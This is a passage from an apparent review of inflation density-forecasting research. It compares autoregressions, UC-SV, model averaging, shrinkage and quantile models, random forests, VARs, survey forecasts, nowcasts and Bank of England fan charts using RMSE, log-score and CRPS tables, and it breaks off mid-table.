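The studies above provide little evidence on the inflation surge of 2021–2023. McDougall's dissertation, published as a working paper, covers it using monthly data on British consumer prices from 1996 to June 2025. McDougall forecasts the year-on-year rate one to six months ahead. The competing models are an AR with a constant variance and a version of UC-SV with seasonal waves and mean-reverting volatilities. McDougall uses revised data but gives each model only the observations up to the forecast date.

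The table compares UC-SV, fitted directly to the overall index, with the AR benchmark over three periods. The last column is the part of the differential that better or worse point forecasts would explain, calculated as in the US table.

| Period | Months ahead | AR's RMSE | UC-SV's RMSE | Log score differential | Part from point forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.65 | −0.69 |
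| 2016–2019 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| 2016–2019 | 6 | 1.61 | 0.67 | +1.74 | +0.88 |
| 2020–2023 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | +0.55 | −0.02 |
| 2020–2023 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.02 | +1.49 | +0.12 |
| 2020–2023 | 6 | 3.72 | 2.58 | +2.94 | +0.37 |
| 2024–mid-2025 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.34 | −0.20 |
| 2024–mid-2025 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | +0.22 | +0.37 |
| 2024–mid-2025 | 6 | 2.97 | 1.00 | +3.09 | +1.09 |

One month ahead, the constant AR scored higher than UC-SV in both of the calmer periods, but UC-SV scored higher in the turbulent period, 2020–2023. (McDougall writes that the AR also did better in 2020–2023, but the table of scores shows UC-SV ahead by 0.55.) Before COVID, UC-SV's point errors were twice as large as the AR's, which accounts for its entire shortfall. In 2020–2023 the two models' errors were almost the same size, so UC-SV scored higher only because its densities widened when inflation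 became volatile.

The gain from time-varying volatility is much larger here than in Clark and Ravazzolo's results, and it has a different source. Their constant-variance AR produced densities that were too wide after the 1970s. The British AR's variance was estimated mostly from calm years before the surge, so its densities were far too narrow when the surge came. In 2020–2023 its 50% intervals contained 6% to 29% of outcomes, depending on the horizon, compared with 30% to 46% for UC-SV. An average log score that includes such an episode will strongly favour any model that can widen its densities.

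UC-SV's intervals were too wide in the calmer periods, however. Its 50% intervals contained 56% to 83% of outcomes before COVID and 64% to 88% after 2023. The excess width therefore lowered its score in the same periods when its one-month-ahead forecasts lost.

#### A benchmark that was too easy to beat

At horizons of two months or more, UC-SV had the higher score in all three periods, and by six months its lead was very large. A differential of +1.74 means that it placed nearly six times as much density on the outcome as the AR did. We should look at the AR before taking this as evidence for UC-SV.

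British inflation averaged 1.91% in 2016–2019, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. A constant forecast of 2%, the Bank of England's target, would therefore have had an RMSE of about 0.85. The AR was already worse than this four months ahead, with an RMSE of 1.03, and at six months its RMSE was 1.61, almost twice that of the constant forecast.

The AR's errors also grew suspiciously fast. If monthly surprises were independent, the RMSE for the year-on-year rate would grow with the square root of the horizon, from 0.18 at one month to 0.44 at six. Instead it grew by about 0.3 with each extra month, so the monthly errors must have tended to go in the same direction. Part of the reason may be that McDougall fitted the AR to prices without seasonal adjustment and gave it no seasonal terms, although British prices tend to fall every January and dip again in July.

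To check the size of the gains, we can compare the two models' six-month scores in each period with the score of a constant density, a normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. We can calculate that score from the means and standard deviations that McDougall reports.

| Average log score, 6 months ahead | AR | UC-SV | Always normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | −3.00 | −1.26 | −1.28 |
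| 2020–2023 | −5.90 | −2.96 | −12.33 |
| 2024–mid-2025 | −4.77 | −1.68 | −1.46 |

Six months ahead, UC-SV's pre-COVID lead is 1.74 over the AR but only 0.02 over the constant density. In the latest period, it leads the AR by 3.09 but trails the constant density by 0.22. The longer-horizon gains in the calm periods therefore mainly reflect the AR's poor forecasts. In 2020–2023 the constant density would have performed very badly, and UC-SV's log score would have been more than 9 points higher per month because it can move its centre and widen.

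UC-SV has a similar problem at the shortest horizon. One month ahead, the error in the year-on-year rate comes almost entirely from the new month's price change. In 2016–2019 monthly price changes had a standard deviation of 0.32 points around a mean of 0.16, which is close to one-twelfth of 2%. Forecasting the same small price rise every month would have given an RMSE of about 0.32, lower than UC-SV's 0.36. McDougall notes sharp spikes in UC-SV's one-month forecasts, especially in 2017. Adding a third seasonal wave did not reduce UC-SV's errors.

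A fairer comparison would give the AR seasonal terms and add a version of UC-SV with constant volatility, which McDougall suggests as a next step. Until someone runs it, the strongest evidence for drifting volatility in these data is the one-month result for 2020–2023. The AR's point forecasts were as good as UC-SV's in that case, so the AR's weakness at longer horizons cannot explain the 0.55.

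## Small models against large data sets and machine learning

Hundreds of economic, survey and financial series might help to predict inflation, and small models ignore nearly all of them. Estimating a separate, unrestricted coefficient for every series would usually lower the log score, because the estimation error would outweigh the added information. Larger methods try to avoid this loss by averaging over many small regressions, shrinking most coefficients towards zero, or combining the series into a few common factors. Several of these methods have beaten small models, more convincingly a year ahead than a month or a quarter ahead.

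### Choosing predictors as the data arrive

With 14 possible predictors, a forecaster can build $2^{14}=16{,}384$ regressions. Koop and Korobilis (2009), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, ran all of them on quarterly US inflation and updated the weight on each one every quarter. The predictors include unemployment, housing starts, interest rates, money growth, commodity prices and household inflation expectations from the University of Michigan survey. Each regression also includes an intercept and two lags of inflation. Its coefficients drift over time, and its shock variance follows recent squared errors.

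When forecasting quarter $t$, they give regression $k$ a weight proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} p_k(y_{t-i})^{\alpha^i},$$

where $p_k(y_{t-i})$ is the density that the regression had forecast for the outcome $i$ quarters ago. The logarithm of the weight is therefore a discounted sum of past log scores. If $\alpha=0.99$, a score from five years ago counts about 80% as much as the latest one, and if $\alpha=0.95$ it counts about 35% as much. A second forgetting factor, $\lambda$, sets how fast the coefficients drift. Dynamic model averaging combines all the forecasts using these weights, while dynamic model selection uses only the regression with the highest weight.

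Koop and Korobilis used real-time data and added up the log scores from 1970 to 2008, or 156 quarters at the shortest horizon. At longer horizons they forecast average inflation over the next four or eight quarters. The table shows each method's total log score minus that of UC-SV.

| Total log score relative to UC-SV | GDP price index, 1 quarter | 4 | 8 | Consumer spending prices, 1 quarter | 4 | 8 |
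|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, both factors 0.95 | +12.9 | +25.4 | +28.2 | +19.7 | +23.4 | +38.2 |
| Averaging, both factors 0.99 | +4.3 | +8.0 | +4.6 | +3.5 | +4.5 | +11.3 |
| Averaging, both factors 0.95 | −9.2 | +2.6 | +6.5 | −7.1 | −0.1 | +15.1 |
| Drifting AR(2) | −3.8 | −1.1 | −7.3 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −9.4 |
| Drifting AR(2) with all 14 predictors | −16.2 | −5.5 | −13.1 | −26.7 | −17.3 | −9.9 |

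For the GDP price index one quarter ahead, the lead of 12.9 is an average log score difference of 0.08 per quarter, or about 9% more density on the outcome. Adding all 14 predictors to the drifting AR lowered its score by 0.08 per quarter. If the predictors were useless, estimation error alone would lower the score by almost as much, about 0.07 per quarter, in a sample that grows from 40 to 196 quarters.

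The drifting AR differs from the averaged regressions only in having no predictors, so their lead over it came from choosing predictors. One quarter ahead, with both factors at 0.99, that lead was 8.1 points for the GDP price index and 5.7 for consumer spending prices. Drift in the coefficients contributed almost nothing. Holding them constant while still letting the weights change lowered the total for the GDP price index by 1.2 points and raised the total for consumer spending prices by 1.1. These comparisons don't test the value of changing volatility, because all these regressions allow for it.

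The sensitivity checks support the same conclusion. For the GDP price index one quarter ahead, allowing faster switching between regressions ($\alpha=0.95$) added 11.8 points relative to selection with both factors at 0.99, while allowing faster drift in the coefficients ($\lambda=0.95$) subtracted 3.5 points.

The method mostly chose small regressions. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the average number of predictors was almost always between zero and three. The Treasury bill rate was useful in the 1970s but dropped out abruptly around 1980. Survey expectations became the main predictor after the mid-1980s. Unemployment mattered little one quarter ahead and somewhat more at longer horizons.

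These results call for caution, partly because Koop and Korobilis report no standard errors. A gain of 8.1 points over 156 quarters is significant at the 5% level only if the quarterly differences have a standard deviation below about 0.33. The results also depend heavily on settings that a forecaster in 1970 would have had to guess. With both factors at 0.95, selection beat UC-SV by 12.9 points for the GDP price index, while averaging over the same regressions scored 9.2 points below UC-SV. Koop and Korobilis suggest that selection did better because it shrinks more strongly and switches faster, but another study found that selection did worse than averaging.

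### Whether the gain comes from predictors or from breaks

That study is *Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World* (Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo, 2009), which averages over regressions with up to 15 predictors and four lags of inflation. The coefficients and the shock variance can have occasional breaks. The averaging weights are ordinary posterior probabilities, which don't discount older data.

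They use real-time data to forecast inflation in the current quarter and in the quarter one year later, and they score the densities with the CRPS. They also run a version with the same kinds of breaks but no predictors, to separate the gains from breaks from the gains from predictors. The table gives RMSE and CRPS relative to UC-SV for 1985 to mid-2011, and values below 1 are better than UC-SV.

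| Ratio to UC-SV | Consumer spending prices: RMSE, current quarter | CRPS, current quarter | CRPS, a year later | GDP price index: RMSE, current quarter | CRPS, current quarter | CRPS, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lags only, breaks in coefficients and variance | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Predictors, breaks in coefficients and variance | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
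| Predictors, breaks in variance only | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Predictors, no breaks | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Constant AR | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 1.22 |

For consumer spending prices, adding predictors to the model with both kinds of breaks reduced the RMSE of current-quarter forecasts by 13% but did not improve their CRPS. Since the centres of the forecasts improved, their widths or shapes must have become worse. Predictors helped the density forecasts more for the GDP price index, where the best version with predictors had a CRPS 9% lower than the version with lags only.

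Breaks in the variance helped in all four comparisons, lowering the CRPS of the model with predictors by about 6% in the current quarter and by 9% to 14% a year later. Adding breaks in the coefficients as well raised the CRPS in three of the four. Koop and Korobilis likewise found that drift in the coefficients added little to a model that could change its predictors.

The comparison with UC-SV probably makes all the other models look better than they are. For consumer spending prices, the lags-only model had nearly the same RMSE as UC-SV, but its CRPS was 13% lower. If errors are normal and the lags-only model's densities had the right width, UC-SV's densities must have been either nearly twice or only about a third as wide as they should have been. They were more likely too wide, because Delle Monache and Petrella also found that too many outcomes fell in the middle of UC-SV's densities.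 A forecaster could have achieved most of the 13% improvement by correcting the width of UC-SV's densities, without any new data.

When Groen and colleagues used only the regression with the highest posterior probability instead of averaging, the CRPS ratio for the GDP price index in the current quarter rose from 0.95 to 1.34, and the ratio for consumer spending prices rose from 0.88 to 0.96. Koop and Korobilis may have found a different result because they used a different score or because their weights treat old data differently. Either way, the success of selection in one study is weak evidence that it is generally better than averaging.

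The gains from predictors and breaks were also uneven across the distribution. Groen and colleagues computed scores that put more weight on one tail. For the GDP price index a year ahead, the full model's ratio was 0.71 in the lower tail and 0.99 in the upper tail. In the longer evaluation from 1980, the upper-tail ratio was 1.25. The full model estimated the risk of unusually low inflation well, but these results don't show that it would have given better warning of a surge.

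The paper also tests a ridge regression, which includes every predictor and shrinks all the coefficients by a fixed rule. Its RMSE was never more than 28% above UC-SV's, but its CRPS was 3 to 22 times as high. Only extremely wide densities could produce that gap, so the result probably reflects how the error variance was set up and is weak evidence about shrinkage.

### Shrinking thousands of coefficients

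Model averaging becomes slow when there are many more than 20 predictors. Korobilis (2020), in *High-dimensional macroeconomic forecasting using message passing algorithms*, instead puts all the predictors into one regression and relies on shrinkage. He summarizes 115 monthly US series by 20 principal components, weighted combinations that capture much of the series' common movement, and includes two lags of each.

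The coefficients in this model don't follow a random walk. Each has a constant part and a separate deviation for every month,

$$y_t=x_t(\tilde\beta+\tilde\beta_t)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ contains the predictors and the lags of inflation. With fewer than 700 months of data, this gives nearly 30,000 coefficients. The prior pulls the coefficients on the components and their monthly deviations towards zero unless the data strongly support another value. A predictor can thus disappear from the model, keep a constant effect, or matter only in certain months. An approximate algorithm estimates the model for the whole forecasting exercise in minutes, whereas some of its simulation-based rivals take hours.

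Korobilis evaluated the forecasts on the second half of a sample running from 1959 to mid-2016. He tried two forms of the forecasting equation, one that predicts the difference between average inflation over the horizon and the latest monthly rate, and one that predicts average inflation directly. The table gives some results for consumer prices, relative to a constant AR(2).

| Form of the equation and model | Mean squared error, 1 month | Mean squared error, 12 months | Log of average density, 1 month | Log of average density, 12 months |
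|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference: drifting AR(2) | 1.01 | 1.22 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Difference: UC-SV | 1.03 | 1.31 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Difference: large model | 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.20 | +0.32 |
| Direct: drifting AR(2) | 0.85 | 0.59 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Direct: UC-SV | 0.91 | 0.64 | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Direct: large model | 0.94 | 0.77 | +0.19 | +0.14 |

The large model's mean squared error 12 months ahead was 42% lower than the drifting AR's when the equation predicted the difference, but 31% higher when it predicted inflation directly. Korobilis concludes that predictors matter more than drift in the first case and that the form of drift matters more in the second.

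The first form, an AR(2) for differences, puts the small model at a disadvantage because it bases the forecast on the last three monthly rates, with weights that add up to one. Monthly inflation is noisy, so three months predict the coming year poorly, whereas the large model can use many other price series to filter out the noise. The second form lets a small model's forecast return to a drifting mean. The large model's 42% advantage may therefore come as much from the small model's weakness as from information about the wider economy.

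The density results are harder to use because Korobilis reports the log of the average density, which can reward exaggerated confidence. On this measure, the drifting AR beat the large model at the one-month horizon in both forms. For consumer spending prices, which Korobilis forecast only in the first form, the large model was slightly ahead at one month, with +0.06 against +0.05 for UC-SV and +0.04 for the drifting AR.

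On the average log score, Bernardi and colleagues' method for 229 predictors likewise had no significant advantage over a drifting AR(2) at short horizons.

A different way to restrain a large model is to change how its coefficients move. In Hauzenberger (2020), in *Flexible Mixture Priors for Large Time-varying Parameter Models*, the coefficients follow

$$\alpha_t=\alpha_0+\phi_t(\alpha_{t-1}-\alpha_0)+\varsigma_t,$$

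where $\phi_t$ is either 1 or 0 for each coefficient. If it is 1, the coefficient continues its random walk. If it is 0, the coefficient returns to its fixed level $\alpha_0$, apart from a new random shock $\varsigma_t$. The size of the typical shock also depends on which case applies, so the model can combine long quiet periods with sudden jumps.

Hauzenberger reports that the approach forecasts US data well relative to a wide range of competitors and tends to improve accuracy even in large VARs. The benchmarks include models with ordinary random-walk coefficients and models with occasional breaks. The gain over those models comes from better describing how coefficients drift, so it doesn't show whether a large VAR's predictors are worth including.

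### Separate trends for separate quantiles

A model can also become more flexible without new data. UC-SV has a single drifting trend, and its density is roughly symmetric around that trend. In *Modeling tail risks of inflation using unobserved component quantile regressions*, Pfarrhofer (2021) gives each of 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, its own drifting level, so the upper tail can move up while the median stays where it is.

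To estimate the $p$-quantile, he uses the loss function

$$\rho_p(x)=x\left(p-\mathbf 1\{x<0\}\right),$$

where $x$ is the outcome minus the quantile. For the 95% quantile, each point by which inflation exceeds the quantile costs 0.95, and each point by which it falls short costs 0.05. The expected loss is lowest at the level that inflation exceeds 5% of the time. Because each quantile has its own regression, the estimated 90% quantile can end up above the 95% one, and Pfarrhofer smooths the estimates to restore their order.

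He applied his quantile model to quarterly consumer prices in the US, the UK and the euro area up to 2020. The benchmarks were UC-SV and a version of it in which volatility also affects the level of inflation. The quantile model was competitive overall and did particularly well in the tails. Its densities were sometimes skewed and occasionally had fat tails.

None of these models has any predictors, so the gain here comes from the shape of the distribution. Changes in volatility still mattered in the US and the euro area, where the quantile model needed a time-varying scale within each quantile to improve on its rivals. A constant scale was enough for the UK. The most consistent version used a prior that keeps each quantile nearly constant in quiet periods and lets it change quickly in turbulent ones.

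Quantile models suit the CRPS better than the log score. Averaging the quantile loss over all values of $p$ gives half the CRPS. To compute a log score, a researcher needs a density between the quantiles and beyond the outermost ones, and 19 quantiles don't specify one. The tail shape chosen beyond the 95% quantile could then determine the score in a quarter when inflation surges.

### A random forest, a factor model and Bayesian VARs

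*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* tests machine learning directly, using data for the US, the euro area and Switzerland up to April 2025. It compares forecasts of year-on-year inflation made 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The one-month-ahead comparison includes 470 US forecasts, starting in 1986, and 305 Swiss forecasts, starting in 2000.

The small model is an ARIMA(1,1,0), which predicts the next change in the inflation rate from the latest change. The larger models use about 20 series per economy on money, credit, interest rates and prices. None of the series measures wages, output or unemployment, so the study can't show whether such data would have improved the forecasts.

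The machine-learning method is a distributional random forest. It grows many decision trees, each of which sorts past months into groups by their predictor values. To make a forecast, the method weights each past month by how often the trees group it with the current month. The outcomes that followed those past months, with these weights, form the forecast distribution.

| CRPS, lower is better | US, 1 month | US, 3 | US, 6 | US, 12 | Euro area, 1 month | Euro area, 3 | Switzerland, 1 month | Switzerland, 12 |
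|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, with a normal density | 0.206 | 0.441 | 0.669 | 1.017 | 0.182 | 0.432 | 0.159 | 0.703 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 0.191 | 0.436 | 0.659 | 1.005 | 0.170 | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.703 |
| Factor model | 0.193 | 0.442 | 0.665 | 1.033 | 0.170 | 0.417 | 0.158 | 0.725 |
| Bayesian VAR, Minnesota prior | 0.250 | 0.480 | 0.715 | 1.100 | 0.219 | 0.550 | 0.191 | 0.766 |
| Random forest | 0.296 | 0.467 | 0.575 | 0.620 | 0.508 | 0.639 | 0.228 | 0.440 |

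One month ahead, the ARIMA model had the lowest CRPS in the US, and it tied with the factor model in the other two economies. The factor model uses the same series as the Bayesian VARs but compresses them into a few common factors. At this horizon, the additional data neither worsened nor improved its forecasts.

The VARs did much worse, and their number of coefficients can't be the main reason. With a prior that applies no shrinkage, the US VAR has 21 coefficients in its inflation equation and a sample that grows from 313 to over 780 months. Estimation error should raise its mean squared error by about 4%, but its mean squared error was 82% higher than the ARIMA model's, even though the VAR contains that model as a special case. Priors that shrink the coefficients hardly helped. The relations between inflation and the other series were probably unstable, or extreme values of some predictors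 distorted the forecasts.

At 12 months the ranking reversed. The forest's CRPS was 38% lower than the ARIMA model's in the US and 37% lower in Switzerland. The study attributes this to the forest's use of longer inflation lags.

Another explanation is that the ARIMA model is a weak competitor at that horizon. It treats almost every change in inflation as permanent, so its forecast for next year stays close to the current rate. If the current rate contained no information about inflation a year later, a no-change forecast would have twice the error variance of a forecast of the correct mean, and therefore an RMSE 41% higher. The ARIMA model's RMSE was 40% higher than the forest's in the US and 44% higher in Switzerland. A small model that returned to a well-estimated mean might therefore have matched the forest, but the study includes no such model.

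#### Calibration

The study also tested calibration with e-values and, for forecasts one month ahead, treated a value of about 100 as a clear rejection. In the US, the ARIMA and no-change forecasts failed this test, with e-values that peaked at about 18,000 and 1,900. Most of the evidence built up in the 1990s. The factor model followed a similar path. Its densities were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. Opposite errors partly cancel out in a full-sample histogram, and a standard full-sample test did not reject any of these three models at the 5% level.

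The Bayesian VARs were overconfident. Their one-month-ahead e-values exceeded $10^{22}$ in the US, mainly because of the 2008–2009 financial crisis. In the euro area, the inflation surge of 2021–2022 revealed the same overconfidence. The ARIMA model's e-value there reached only 200, at the end of the sample. In Switzerland, where inflation was calmer, the ARIMA, no-change and factor-model forecasts passed at every horizon.

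The VARs are overconfident at long horizons partly because the study computes their variance by adding up the variances of the monthly changes, as if forecast errors in different months were independent. The gap between the no-change and ARIMA errors in the US suggests that successive changes in inflation have a correlation of about 0.4. If so, the computed standard deviation is about a third too small at 12 months. The independence assumption can't explain the failures one month ahead, which are more likely to come from the VARs' constant shock variance.

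The forest's main fault was that its one-month-ahead densities were too wide in all three economies, and the tests clearly rejected calibration in the US and Switzerland. At longer horizons, the e-values gave no evidence against calibration, but they also have less power there.

#### How the log score might change the ranking

The CRPS rankings need not hold under the log score, because a random forest can't forecast an inflation rate outside the range of its past data. Euro area inflation had not been much above 4% before 2021, and in 2022 it passed 10%. In the one-month-ahead forecasts, 11 euro area outcomes, about 6% of the total, fell outside the forest's whole forecast distribution. In the US the share was 1.7%.

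A single month with inflation outside the forest's distribution would make its average log score minus infinity unless the researcher first smoothed the distribution, and the result would then depend largely on how much smoothing was used. The forest also left some US and Swiss outcomes outside its distribution, so even its large lead at 12 months might disappear under a different score.

The log score would also penalise the euro area VARs more heavily than the CRPS does. At 12 months, the VAR with the Minnesota prior had a CRPS 39% higher than the ARIMA model's. In about 9% of months, the outcome was so far above the forecast that the computed PIT was exactly 1. For a normal density, rounding produces this value only when the outcome is more than about eight standard deviations above the mean. Each such outcome scores at least 34 points lower than an outcome at the centre, so these months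 alone would lower the average log score by about 3.

### Larger models that won on the log score

Although these VARs failed, other Bayesian VARs have forecast inflation well. Ertl, Fortin, Hlouskova and co-authors (2024) found that mixed-frequency Bayesian VARs had the best log scores for inflation in euro area countries that import much of their energy. These models combine monthly and quarterly series, so a forecaster can use each new monthly figure without waiting for the quarter to end.

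This result fits the earlier argument that timely data can matter more than the number of parameters. When an energy shock hits an importing country, fuel and gas prices can move before the full effect reaches consumer prices. An autoregression can't reflect the shock until the inflation figures begin to rise, and by then the quarters with the largest differences in log score may already have passed.

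## Forecasts issued by central banks and professional forecasters

The comparisons so far come from researchers who ran models on past data and already knew how inflation had turned out. Unlike forecasters who publish before the outcome, they could choose lags, priors and predictors that happened to suit the period, even though they kept later data out of the estimation.

Published forecasts also have drawbacks as evidence. A quarterly survey gives only four forecasts a year at each horizon, and researchers cannot rerun the forecasters' judgement on another decade or remove one of their information sources. A researcher can also reintroduce hindsight when picking the benchmark or turning a published point forecast into a density.

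### The US survey against a no-change density

*Predicting Inflation* uses the Philadelphia Fed's survey for 59 quarters from 1995 to early 2010. The panellists give quarterly inflation only as a single number, so the paper builds a density by giving each answer the same probability. The no-change density gives a 5% probability to each of the 20 latest quarterly inflation rates. A third density is normal and centred on the panel's median, with a width based on the median's errors over the past 40 quarters.

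The table shows the CRPS of each, in percentage points. One quarter ahead means the current quarter.

| Period | Quarters ahead | Panel's answers | Panel's median, width from past errors | No-change density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 1995–2000 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 1995–2000 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2001–2005 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 2001–2005 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
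| 2001–2005 | 4 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2006–early 2010 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 2006–early 2010 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| 2006–early 2010 | 4 | 2.15 | 1.96 | 1.95 |

The panel's lead for the current quarter varied widely between periods. Its CRPS was 34% lower than the no-change density's in 1995–2000, 6% lower in 2001–2005 (not statistically significant), and 53% lower from 2006. The 17 quarters from 2006 account for about three-quarters of the panel's total lead. They include the last quarter of 2008, when consumer prices fell sharply. Forecasters who answered in the middle of that quarter could already see that oil prices had collapsed.

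Four quarters ahead, the no-change density had the lower CRPS in every period because the panel's density was too narrow. The panel's members agreed with one another more than their past accuracy justified. Better point forecasts do not explain the result. In 1995–2000 the mean absolute error was 0.95 for the panel and 0.96 for the no-change forecast. Basing the width of the panel's density on past errors removed half of the CRPS gap in 1995–2000 and most of it in later periods.

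The no-change density dates from 2010, so its design benefits from some hindsight about earlier years. In 1995–2000 a normal density centred on the latest inflation rate did better three quarters ahead, with a CRPS of 0.57 against 0.63, but over the whole sample it did much worse, at 1.51 against 1.10. A forecaster in 1995 would not have known which of the two to use. The UC-SV model partly avoids this choice because its response to the latest rate depends on the estimated volatilities.

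Combining the survey with recent inflation worked about as well as picking the better of the two at each horizon. A mixture of two normal densities, one centred on the panel's median and the other on the no-change median, had a CRPS of 0.68 for the current quarter and 1.10 five quarters ahead. The panel alone had 0.69 and 1.27, and the no-change density alone had 1.08 and 1.11.

### Why current prices help

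A forecast for a period that has already begun is called a nowcast. *Nowcasting Inflation* (Knotek and Zaman, 2024) explains why nowcasts of US inflation can be so accurate. The consumer price index (CPI) for a month comes out in the middle of the next month, but oil prices are available daily and gasoline prices weekly. Gasoline is a small part of household spending, but its price is volatile enough to drive much of the monthly movement in inflation.

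If gasoline makes up 4% of the index and costs 10% more this quarter than last, the increase adds 0.4% to the price level, or about 1.6 percentage points to annualized quarterly inflation.

Knotek and Zaman's small model uses ten data series. It forecasts core and food inflation for each missing month as the average of the previous 12 months. It estimates gasoline inflation from oil and pump prices, then combines the three forecasts using a regression fitted to recent data. When there isn't enough information on gasoline, the model uses the 12-month average of overall inflation instead.

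They compared this model with Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 business economists, using the data available on each survey date. The table gives the RMSE for quarterly CPI inflation from 1999 to 2022.

| Date of forecast | Model | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Second month | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| Third month | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Following month, before the last CPI figure | 0.26 | 0.43 |

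If the densities have the right width, the model's improvement between the first and second months raises its log score by 0.37. That is about twice the gain from adding both stochastic volatility and drifting coefficients to an AR in Clark and Ravazzolo's US results. More series don't necessarily help, however. Knotek and Zaman report that a random forest using 150 series was about as accurate as their ten-series model.

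### The log scores of density nowcasts

Knotek and Zaman also compared density nowcasts with the Philadelphia Fed's survey. For the survey, they centred a normal density on the panel's median and set its variance from the median's errors over a short rolling window, so they chose the widths rather than taking them from the panel.

The table shows the model's average log score minus the survey's. The CPI comparison starts in late 2000 and the others in 2007. The second row is calculated from the first and third. The last row shows how much of the 2020–2022 lead better point forecasts would explain, using the earlier conversion from RMSE.

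| Period | CPI | Core CPI | Consumer spending prices (PCE) | Core PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample, to 2022 | +0.61 | +1.18 | +0.42 | +0.53 |
| Up to 2019 | +0.39 | +0.57 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 2020–2022 | +2.02 | +3.82 | +0.82 | +2.84 |
| Part of the 2020–2022 lead from point forecasts | +0.28 | +0.57 | +0.27 | +0.63 |

Up to 2019, the model placed about 48% more density on realized CPI inflation than the survey-based density did. The two performed equally well over that period for core PCE inflation, which excludes energy, and the model's entire lead on that measure came from the 12 quarters after the pandemic began. We would expect this pattern if the model's main advantage in normal times is its use of gasoline prices.

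The lead for core CPI doesn't fit this explanation, but it may have come from a few quarters in which the survey-based density scored very badly. In *Real-Time Density Nowcasts of US Inflation* (Knotek and Zaman, 2020), a combination of 132 models beat the survey's average log score for core CPI by 0.71 from 2007 to mid-2015, although the RMSEs were almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.58. The p-value of 0.185 implies that the quarterly score differences had a standard deviation of about 3. With such similar point errors, differences that large probably mean that the survey-based density was far too narrow in those few quarters.

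Most of the lead in 2020–2022 also came from the widths of the densities, so it is weak evidence that the model used better information than the panel. The point forecasts are a fairer test of that. Knotek and Zaman had published the model in 2017, so they couldn't have designed it to suit the pandemic. Its RMSE for CPI inflation in 2020–2022 was 25% lower than the panel's, though the panel became more accurate at the end of 2022, when inflation began to ease.

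In their 2020 paper, Knotek and Zaman also compared several ways of weighting their models. Weights chosen to make the PITs as uniform as possible gave the best-calibrated densities for overall inflation, but weights based on past log scores gave higher log scores. The calibration-based weights favoured models whose densities reflected the uncertainty in their forecasts well but whose point forecasts were less accurate.

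### How wide a survey density should be

The Philadelphia Fed's panellists give probabilities for some inflation measures, so researchers could score those instead of constructing a density. Knotek and Zaman summarize Clements's *Are Macroeconomic Density Forecasts Informative?* (2018) as finding that the variances in the survey's densities were less accurate than those from simple statistical models. This was one reason they used past errors. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee also uses past errors to describe the uncertainty around its projections.

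Another reason was that the panel's histograms cover inflation over a whole calendar year, so the horizon shrinks from one survey to the next. Only the fourth-quarter survey is comparable with a nowcast for a single quarter.

Past errors are a good guide to forecast uncertainty only while volatility is stable. If the standard deviation of the errors suddenly doubles, then four quarters later a 20-quarter window contains 16 calm quarters and four volatile ones. The density's standard deviation is then 63% of the correct value, which lowers the expected log score by 0.29 per quarter. With a 40-quarter window, the figures are 57% and 0.48. A shorter window adapts faster but gives a noisier estimate in calm periods.

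Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2017), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, jointly model how the uncertainty of forecast errors changes over time at several horizons. The width of the density around a published forecast can then vary over time, as it does in an autoregression with stochastic volatility. A small statistical model sets this width, while the point forecast can still reflect judgement and current prices. McDougall's one-month-ahead results for Britain in 2020–2023 suggest how much a time-varying width can matter.

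### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing density forecasts of inflation in 1996, as fan charts whose shaded bands show ranges of probability. Its Monetary Policy Committee chose a mean, a variance and a degree of skewness for inflation one and two years ahead, and staff interpolated for the other quarters. The density was a two-piece normal,

$$f(y)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right),$$

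where $\sigma_j$ is $\sigma_1$ below the most likely rate $\mu$ and $\sigma_2$ above it. The probability of inflation above $\mu$ is $\sigma_2/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$, so a committee worried about high inflation would choose a larger $\sigma_2$.

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the inflation fan charts were relatively well calibrated and the GDP growth fan charts less so. Quantile regressions beat the fan charts in some respects, especially in the tails. However, they built the regressions afterwards, while the committee had to publish its fan charts in advance.

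#### A drifting VAR as an alternative

Cogley and colleagues proposed building fan charts from their VAR with drifting coefficients and volatility. They compared the VAR's density forecast with the one the Bank published in February 2003 for year-on-year inflation in the fourth quarter of that year. They did not score the two forecasts, but the probabilities in each show how much better or worse one would have scored than the other at any outcome.

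| Inflation in late 2003 | Bank's probability | VAR's probability | Bank's log score minus the VAR's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | under 0.05 | 0.147 | −1.08 or lower |
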